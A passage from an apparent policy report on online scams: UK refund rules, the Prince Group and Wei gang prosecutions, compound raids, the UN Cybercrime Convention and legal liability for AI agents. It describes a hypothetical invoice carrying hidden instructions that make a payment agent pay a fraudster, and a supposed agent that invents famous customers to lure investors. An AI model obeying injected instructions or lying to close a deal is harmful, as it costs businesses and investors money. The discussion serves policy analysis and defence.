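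The largest possible fine is 6 percent of Meta's worldwide yearly turnover. If $16 billion was about 10 percent of its turnover, the maximum is a little under $10 billion, more than Meta earns in a year from the adverts most likely to be scams. But at $7 billion a year, those adverts would have brought in more than $18 billion worldwide between April 2024, when the Commission opened the case, and its preliminary finding. A fine that comes years later and may be far below the maximum is a weaker incentive than having to reimburse each victim.

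Reuters' figures don't prove that Meta tolerates fraud to make money. The company has commercial reasons to remove scam adverts, since users who lose money may leave and honest advertisers don't want to appear beside scams. But those incentives reflect only part of the harm, because victims lose much more than the price of the advert.

British data suggest that a law aimed only at platforms would leave out much of the money lost to scams. In the first half of 2026, 58 percent of authorised payment scams began on platforms and 16 percent on telephone networks, Business Quarter reports, but scams of each kind accounted for 33 percent of losses. The average scam that began with a call or text therefore took about £4,700, compared with £1,300 for one that began online. AI voices could make telephone scams cheaper to run, but Britain's refund rule does not make telephone companies liable.

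Banks also have a financial interest in this argument. UK Finance wants the strongest duties for the largest platforms, where it says fraud is most common, and any contribution from platforms would save the banks it represents money. Banks would still need their own incentive to stop fraud, because only they can close a mule account or hold a payment.

### Careless customers and false claims

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else will pay. A customer who expects a refund might ignore a warning and send the money.

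British firms have rejected about 3 percent of claims because the customer took too little care, and the regulator sees no sign that people have become significantly less careful. The low rejection rate is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care was hard to apply even to customers they considered careless. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its cases, while others never used it.

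Low awareness of the rule is better evidence on whether refunds make people careless. In January 2025 only 24 percent of consumers knew the rule existed, and people who haven't heard of a refund can't become careless because of it. A regulator's survey of more than 1,500 adults also found that refunded victims felt more vigilant afterwards, according to FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*. They may not be better at spotting the next scam, but losing money is frightening even when it is refunded. Carelessness could still increase as more people learn about the rule.

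False claims seem rare too. Firms rejected 0.5 percent of claims by value because they had confirmed that the customer was lying. That would be less than £2 million of the £350 million in domestic scams that Frontier Economics estimates for 2025. The figure includes only the liars whom banks caught, and some firms suspect that there are more. A customer could send money to an accomplice, report it as a scam and claim a refund, but the receiving bank would have to pay half of that refund, which gives it a reason to investigate the accomplice.

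### Costs for honest customers and small firms

Banks that have to pay for missed scams may stop more legitimate payments. Frontier Economics found that banks applied extra checks mostly to riskier transactions, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and found no clear sign that people were using instant transfers less. It did not estimate the monetary value of the inconvenience.

Frontier Economics calculates the rule's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million by subtracting firms' extra costs from the £73 million fall in fraud. Before the rule began, the regulator estimated that delays and extra checks would cost £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that as well gives a range from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million. The financial case is therefore positive on most assumptions but not overwhelming. These figures exclude the distress that victims avoid and any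 growth in fraud that the rule prevented.

Total refunds hardly changed, because firms refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. But the cost shifted between firms, with one paying £14 million less a year and another £18 million more. For most firms, refunds changed by less than 0.5 percent of revenue, but at one they rose by 2.6 percent of revenue.

That could be a serious burden for a young company with thin profits, and some firms fear it will discourage newcomers. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence of more closures or fewer new entrants in the first year. Some of the burden is deliberate, because a firm that attracts customers with quick, lightly checked accounts may also attract money mules. If small firms were exempt, scammers would know to open accounts with them.

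### Fraud that moves abroad or into cryptocurrency

Scammers can respond to the British rule by asking for payments it doesn't cover. Losses from personal accounts through scam payments sent abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million between 2023 and 2025.

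The rise in foreign payments is a clearer sign of displacement than the rise in cryptocurrency scams, because it began after a stable period. Cryptocurrency scams were already growing in 2023, before the rule started, and they have grown in other countries too. Most firms also included them in the total that fell by £73 million, so subtracting the whole increase in cryptocurrency scams from that fall would count much of the increase twice.

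Frontier Economics tested how much displacement could matter. It added £18 million to the benefits for scams that victims had not yet reported, then assumed that the rule had caused the entire £39 million rise in foreign payments. The result ranged from a net loss of £4 million to a net gain of £8 million. Even at the highest estimate of firms' costs, the benefits would cover the costs if the rule caused less than about 90 percent of that rise.

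If AI agents can patiently guide victims through the extra steps of moving money by other routes, fraud could shift away from domestic bank transfers, and a refund rule limited to those transfers would protect a shrinking share of victims. Extending liability to cryptocurrency exchanges would protect some of the others, but only if they used exchanges that their country can regulate.

### When the scammer deceives the customer's own AI agent

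Liability for a scam can depend on whether a person or an AI read the scammer's messages, even though it may not depend on which of them wrote the messages. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical small business that lets an AI agent pay its routine invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions that change the bank details, and the agent pays the wrong account.

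The owner allowed the agent to make payments, so the bank could argue that the transfer was authorised. But the British refund rule covers scams that deceive "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only software. The business could have no protection under either the rules on unauthorised payments or the refund rule.

A court might decide that permission to pay invoices did not include permission to follow a fraudster's instructions. The ruling could also depend on how much freedom the owner gave the agent, such as whether it could choose recipients or pay only suppliers whose bank details the owner had already checked.

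Under Calabresi's test, the agent's developer would bear part of the liability, since it can make every copy refuse new bank details until a person confirms them. Britain's refund rule doesn't make the developer liable, so if the bank refuses to pay, the business has to bear the loss or try to recover it from the developer.

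## Raids, sanctions and prosecutions

Refund laws put pressure on banks and platforms, but the people running a scam can try again whenever a bank stops a payment. Governments can also act against those people directly. Governments made their biggest seizure so far in the case against Chen Zhi, founder and chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with dozens of businesses in more than 30 countries.

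In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen with conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds*, Prince Group dealt publicly in property and financial services while secretly running romance-baiting compounds across Cambodia. These allegations have not been proven.

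### What the charges reveal about scale

Prosecutors also asked a court to let the government keep 127,271 bitcoin already in its custody, then worth about $15 billion. That is more than the United States Institute of Peace's estimate of annual scam revenue in Cambodia. At $130,000 per worker a year, about 11,500 workers would need ten years to bring in that much. Yet the charges describe hundreds of trafficked workers, and an FBI official spoke of thousands.

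The rise in bitcoin's price may explain much of the difference. If the group had acquired its coins at an average of $20,000 each, they would have cost about $2.5 billion, roughly what 2,000 workers could bring in over ten years. The group also made money from online gambling and from mining cryptocurrency (running computers that earn new coins). Prosecutors say stolen money paid for the mining, and that Chen boasted "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". The $15 billion is therefore a poor measure of what victims lost.

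The compounds had already automated some of their work. Chen allegedly kept documents about "phone farms", automated call centres with thousands of phones and millions of mobile numbers. The group still held workers behind high walls and barbed wire, presumably because it needed them to win the trust of the people it reached by phone.

The operation also relied on people to cash out the proceeds, some of them far from Cambodia. A network in Brooklyn allegedly helped transfer and launder millions of dollars from more than 250 victims across the United States. Other associates split cryptocurrency among scores of addresses and then gathered it into a few. Chen personally held the private keys, the secret codes that control the coins.

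One man held the money from thousands of conversations, which made him a far more valuable target than any of his workers. The bitcoin was worth about 140 times as much as the money recovered in a 2026 crackdown on cybercrime in Africa, which led to 1,462 arrests and recovered a little over $105 million, according to Anjum and Abdalla's *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026). But the Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how it had gained control of the coins, so it is hard to judge whether police could do the same to other organisers.

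### Chen in China, the bitcoin in America

The American government is claiming the bitcoin through civil forfeiture, a lawsuit over the property itself that doesn't require the owner's conviction. On the day prosecutors announced the charges, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Chen and his associates, and Britain announced its own. Sanctions freeze assets within a government's reach and bar its citizens and companies from dealing with the people listed. Forfeiture and sanctions could both begin while Chen was still at large.

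Sanctions are well suited to a conglomerate because it has offices, bank accounts and trading partners that can refuse its business. A lone organiser with rented computers and a few cryptocurrency wallets would have much less for a government to freeze.

Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026, and the Chinese authorities formally arrested him on 6 July. Citing the magazine Caixin, Zhang reported in *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (2026) that prosecutors then dropped a charge of concealing criminal proceeds and added charges of copyright infringement and intentional injury. The injury charge could bring the death penalty. Cambodia also extradited Liu Ren, who Chinese police say founded a group that ran several gambling platforms and aggressively solicited Chinese citizens (Zhang, *Top operative of China-born tycoon Chen Zhi extradited from Cambodia*,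 2026).

The United States has the bitcoin, but its prosecutors would need China, which is holding Chen, to hand him over before they could try him in person. The charges carry up to 40 years in prison.

On 13 October 2026, Chinese courts sentenced three leaders of another compound gang, run by the Wei family, to death, three other defendants to life in prison and 55 more to between three and 24 years, according to Xinhua's *China sentences 3 from northern Myanmar telecom fraud ring to death* (2026). The family had set up several compounds in Kokang, where it controlled an armed militia. According to the courts, its fraud and gambling had involved 12.2 billion yuan ($1.81 billion) since 2019. If these activities continued until rival forces took Kokang in January 2024, the total averages about $360 million a year, roughly what 2,800 compound workers take in annually.

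Some of the most serious charges in these cases are for violence. The Wei gang's convictions included murder, and the charge that could bring Chen a death sentence concerns bodily injury. Prosecutors could not bring such charges against an organiser who used only software. The American case would change less, because neither of its two counts requires captive workers.

### Raids in Myanmar and Cambodia

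Southeast Asian governments have often acted under pressure from abroad. *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025) links that pressure to incidents such as the kidnapping of the Chinese actor Wang Xing in Thailand and the murder of a Korean tourist near a Cambodian compound. Cambodia and Myanmar responded with crackdowns and thousands of arrests. Even 5,000 arrests would be less than 2 percent of the estimated 300,000 people working in the compounds, and many of those people are captives whom companies can replace.

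More than 1,400 Indonesians asked their embassy to help them leave Cambodia after some scam centres there closed, according to a video that accompanies Zhang's report on the new charges. But the closures don't seem to have shrunk the industry overall. In early 2026 Neal Jetton, who leads INTERPOL's work on cybercrime, said he had not seen trafficking into Southeast Asia fall. The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* reports his view that the centres are more likely to evolve than disappear. The UN's migration agency has since said the trafficking is surging.

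There is also some evidence that operations moved. In the same Bloomberg article, republished by The Star, INTERPOL human trafficking analyst Stephanie Baroud said that more centres were appearing in the Americas, Africa and the Middle East. Some had features that suggested links to Southeast Asian gangs, while local groups ran others. Those with apparent links to the gangs may be the same businesses, reopened after a raid. The local ones look more like imitations and might have opened even without the raids in Cambodia, so a count of new centres overstates how much fraud the raids pushed elsewhere.

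A rough calculation suggests why companies survive raids. A compound with 1,000 workers takes in about $10.8 million a month. If a raid freed every worker and closed the business for two months, the company would lose about $22 million in revenue. Replacing the workers at $5,000 each, the price one recruiter charged for Akshit, would cost another $5 million, bringing the total to about a fifth of a year's revenue. Managers lose much less when police warn them in advance, because they can move the workers before the raid.

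Another option is to cut off supplies. Ang recounts that in October 2025 the news agency AFP found scam centres in Myanmar using more than 2,000 Starlink satellite internet devices, and that their maker, SpaceX, disabled them. SpaceX could do this without sending anyone into a militia's territory.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The victims, organisers and money of a single scam can be in three different countries, so police often need evidence from abroad. The UN adopted a Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024 to make this evidence easier to get. Countries that join must outlaw a set of computer crimes, including fraud, and help one another to investigate them. They must also share electronic evidence of other serious crimes, which the convention defines as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

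Each country must keep a contact point open day and night for urgent requests, and its authorities must be able to order a company to preserve data. If both countries had joined, for example, a Thai investigator who found a scammer's ChatGPT account could ask the American authorities to have the records preserved while a formal request went through.

Countries can also use the convention as a legal basis for extradition. Azerbaijan will do so, but Vietnam will only with countries that treat the convention the same way, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

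The UN Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed it by 4 December 2026, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. After the signing ceremony in October 2025, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, had expected that reaching 40 would not take long.

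China, Cambodia, Laos and Thailand have signed the convention. Myanmar had not signed by late September 2026, judging by the changes recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database. The United States, where several of the largest AI and social media companies are based, has not signed either. Even with the missing ratifications, the convention would therefore not yet help with the Myanmar compounds or the records of OpenAI and Anthropic.

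### Human rights objections

Critics fear that governments will use the same powers against their opponents. Civil society organisations warned before the signing that the convention would "facilitate human rights abuses across borders" (epicenter.works, *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime*, 2025). For example, if a country punishes criticism of its ruler with five years in prison, the criticism counts as a serious crime, and the country could ask another for the critic's messages. The second country may refuse if it believes the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, but a friendly government might not want to refuse.

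The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on the UNCC ahead of the Signing Ceremony* (2025) adds that governments could harass technology companies' employees. More than 160 technology firms, including Meta and Dell, warned during the negotiations that the UN cybercrime convention could criminalize security researchers, according to The Jakarta Post's *More than 60 UN members sign cybercrime treaty opposed by rights groups* (2025).

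A carelessly drafted law against data interference could criminalise research on fraud. Kanich and colleagues, for example, measured spam sales by joining a criminal botnet and altering the links in its emails. Azerbaijan has limited this risk by declaring that it will punish data interference only where it causes serious harm.

Russia, which first proposed a convention, wanted a broader text than the final one. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating a protocol that could widen the convention's scope. China wants to outlaw deliberately spreading false information with AI, while Russia's much longer list of proposed offences includes extremism and the criminal use of AI. Anjum and Abdalla reply that the convention already covers crimes committed with AI, because its offences don't depend on the technology used. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have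 urged restraint.

A separate AI offence seems unnecessary, at least for fraud, because lying to get someone's savings is already a crime. The harder problem is finding the person responsible.

### Policing an operation without workers

Automation would make some of this work harder. Ling Li, who co-wrote a book on the compounds, told Ang in 2025 that foreign governments and charities might stop fighting the compounds once their citizens faced less risk of trafficking, and that police would find fewer informants.

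Her warning applies best to countries whose citizens are involved mainly as workers in the compounds. Countries whose citizens lose money would still have a reason to act, and AI translation could create more such countries. But a kidnapped actor gets more news coverage than a retired couple's lost savings, so ministers may feel less pressure to act even when losses are higher.

Baroud doubts that trafficking would end. She expects criminal networks to use their established routes for other purposes, so governments could still have trafficked citizens to rescue even if they lost interest in scam compounds. Jetton expects fewer "worker bees" over time, but he thinks operators will still need recruiters, coordinators, engineers and people to handle the money and the mules.

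A raid on the remaining staff would also do less damage. The hypothetical compound lost $27 million because people take weeks to replace. An operator with a backup of the software and the victims' chats could rent new computing power and resume the same conversations within hours, unless the police had also seized the accounts and the money.

Investigators can also examine computing bills. At the prices in the earlier comparison, a commercial provider would charge between $14,000 and $567,000 a month to generate as many replies as 1,000 workers write. Many lawful companies spend as much, so the bill alone would not look suspicious. It becomes useful once investigators have another clue, such as a wallet that has paid both a model provider and a known launderer.

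Software records can also make up for some of the lost witness testimony. A trafficked worker knows what happened in one department, while an AI agent's records may contain every message it sent and the instructions it followed. Instructions to bring strangers on to a fake investment platform would be strong evidence of the organiser's intent. Organisers can encrypt or delete such records, but they aren't always careful. Prosecutors say Chen kept ledgers showing which fraud his staff ran in which room, and Date Bait's staff gave their victim list to ChatGPT.

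### Whose intent counts

Fraud requires intent. In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 applies to anyone who dishonestly makes a false statement that they know is or might be untrue, in order to gain money or cause a loss. The American wire fraud law covers anyone who devises a scheme to defraud and sends an electronic message to carry it out, or causes someone or something else to send it.

An AI agent can't be guilty under such laws because, as Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the law treats it as software or property, without legal personhood or a guilty mind. An organiser who sets the agent to work can still be guilty. In Squire's marketplace simulation, Claude Sonnet reasoned that the sale was honest because it intended to deliver the furniture. A real scammer who gave it that task would know that no furniture existed, and a court would look at what the scammer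 knew.

Under the existing legal principle of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is responsible for it, and the person used is not guilty. Krook applies this principle to people whom AI agents hire for small jobs. The website RentAHuman already lets agents hire people, and an agent could recruit a money mule in the same way. A mule who believed the job was legitimate would lack criminal intent, but would find that harder to claim after a warning from the bank.

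Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Suppose a business owner asks an agent to find investors for a real product, and the agent invents a list of famous customers. The investors lose money because of a lie that the owner didn't tell or know about. Krook calls this a responsibility gap. He suggests strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for users who take commonly known risks.

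Strict liability would encourage owners to supervise their agents, but it could also criminalise someone whose only mistake was trusting a product. Compensation seems a better remedy for a first mistake. If an owner keeps the agent running after investors complain, a prosecutor can argue that the owner knew about the fraud. This gap in liability matters little for the scam industry, whose organisers plainly intend to steal. They benefit more from being anonymous, like the user in Krook's scenario, because a court can't convict someone the police can't identify.

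The English law also covers false statements submitted to a system that responds to communications, with or without a human involved. A fraudster who tricks a company's AI agent into paying the wrong account can therefore be guilty of fraud even if the company has no right to a refund.

### When a developer or host could be liable

A company that makes or hosts a model is much further from the crime. To convict someone as an accessory in England, prosecutors must show that the person intentionally helped or encouraged the crime. Encouragement can be slight. In *R v Giannetto*, the court said it would be enough if a man told a husband that he intended to kill the husband's wife and the husband answered "oh goody".

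A chatbot faces no legal penalty for encouraging a crime. In *R v Chail* (2023), an AI companion on the app Replika praised Chail's plan to kill the Queen, and the judge found that its words were part of the reason he went ahead. According to Krook, the judge did not decide whether the AI was culpable and did not focus on Replika's liability.

A general provider such as OpenAI, which bans the scammers it finds, would be hard to convict on this basis. The sellers of the Telegram bot for romance scammers were at greater risk of conviction, because they built and advertised their product for that use. The risk for the makers of KT and 007TG is somewhere between the two, since their products also had lawful uses.

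A company can't always escape liability by avoiding the facts. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed its test from criminal law, the US Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A computing host that told its staff not to look into a customer despite repeated police warnings would be at risk, but one that merely had poor monitoring probably would not.

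China's proposal for the UN protocol would go further, because it could make providers of advertising, technical support and payment services liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. That would cover careless companies as well as complicit ones, and give them a strong reason to check their customers. But scammers' requests often look innocent, so a provider at risk of criminal charges might drop many honest customers to be safe.

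Even this standard would be hard to apply to the developer of an open-weight model, who can't see what people do with their copies. A company that rents out the hardware to run those copies at least knows who is paying for it.
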